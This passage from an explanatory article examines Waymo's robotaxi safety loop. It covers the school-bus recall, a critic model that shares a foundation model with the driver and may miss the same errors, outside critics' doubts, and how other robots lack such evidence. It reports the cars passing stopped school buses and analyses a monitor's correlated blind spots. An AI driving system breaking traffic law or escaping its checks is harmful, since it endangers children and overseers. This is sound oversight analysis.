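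Koopman and Widen use a deliberately extreme example to argue that reducing total road deaths is not enough. In it, robotaxis halve road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman and Widen think the public would reject this, and that regulators should also consider who bears the risk and whether the cars are breaking traffic rules. Nothing so severe happened in Waymo's case. A fair comparison would also include how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. Waymo's Safety Board considered human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include them.

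The injury data strongly suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, despite the school-bus problem. But those data are not evidence that the school-bus fix worked.

### "Where's the ground truth?"

Waymo's driver, simulator and critic all come from the same foundation model. If that model fails to recognise a school bus's partly hidden stop arm, the driver may pass the bus, the simulator may never generate a similar scene, and the critic may rate the driving as acceptable.

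Suppose a driver model makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 encounters with a school bus, and the critic misses 10% of mistakes. The critic then misses a mistake in one of every 10,000 encounters. If weaknesses it shares with the driver model cause it to miss half of the mistakes, that rises to one in 2,000. Testing the critic on another driver model's mistakes might not reveal this, because it could still miss only 10% of them.

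Philip Koopman objects to relying on synthetic data to design robotaxis. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" he asks in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, similarly criticizes using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. She thinks companies are not testing enough to know whether the models are good.

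Waymo responded by citing its safety record, which then covered 127 million miles. Its cars had ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and 13 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is a good answer to the objection that the process has no ground truth, because no AI model generated the crash reports. But such evidence takes millions of miles to collect, comes after release, and does not measure how many mistakes the critic misses when nobody is hurt.

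Waymo also has safeguards against what it calls the driver "grading its own homework". It trains the critic for a separate job, checks the driver's paths with the validation layer, and adds expert human judgement to the review. Favarò and colleagues describe a safety-case team that is independent of the people who run the evaluations, and another internal reviewer who checks for bias, though all of these people work for Waymo.

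The school-bus case does not settle the dispute. Waymo's field monitoring caught the first known event, and its engineers found the cause. But the August release reached the public with the fault in it. If the validation layer was working then as Waymo describes it now, it did not stop the cars from breaking a traffic law. The recall filing does not mention the layer or the critic, or attribute the fault to a weakness in the shared model.

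Recordings from outside Waymo would allow a direct test of the critic. The school bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Waymo could match violations recorded by such cameras to its own cars' logs and count how many the critic had flagged. The result would be more informative than any comparison between the critic and the simulator, though it would cover only mistakes that a bus camera can film.

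Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, compares how its system drives in matched real and simulated tests, and reports a "realism score" of 99.7% for its simulator. Waymo says that its world model has the highest realism yet, based on internal benchmarks, but the article gives no equivalent score. Like the warehouse's paired trials, Waabi's method checks the simulator against reality, but it does not show whether a critic recognises bad driving.

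Waabi, Wayve and Tesla are developing end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that these systems alone cannot meet Waymo's safety requirements at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, and that faster approaches may still work.

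Public crash data are not enough to decide between them. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no mileage was available for other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every operator that files federal crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only their mix of crash types, not how often they crash.

### What other robots lack

Waymo's loop has advantages that the loops for most other robots lack. One is the amount of evidence it has about a single activity, since all of the fleet's 271.3 million miles concern driving. A household robot may both wash dishes and fetch medicine, and washing thousands of plates well is little evidence that it will bring the right pills. The 100 warehouse robots have a narrower range of tasks, but each version performs only 280,000 tasks.

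Waymo also maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, so engineers can test the car against known streets and the car can rely on the map when visibility is poor. A warehouse can have a good map of its shelves, though pallets and goods move every day. A household robot's developer cannot map every home before release, and furniture may move between updates.

People outside the company also watch the cars. Police officers, bus cameras, passengers and reporters have recorded or reported Waymo's behaviour, and government crash data provide a crash rate for human drivers as a comparison. Few people outside the household will see what a robot does in a kitchen, and there are no police records of how often people drop a pan or give someone the wrong medicine.

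Waymo owns the recalled vehicles and knows which software each one is running, so it could install the fix on all of them within 13 days. A company that sells household robots may have to fix machines that are switched off, offline or running an old version because the owner refused an update.
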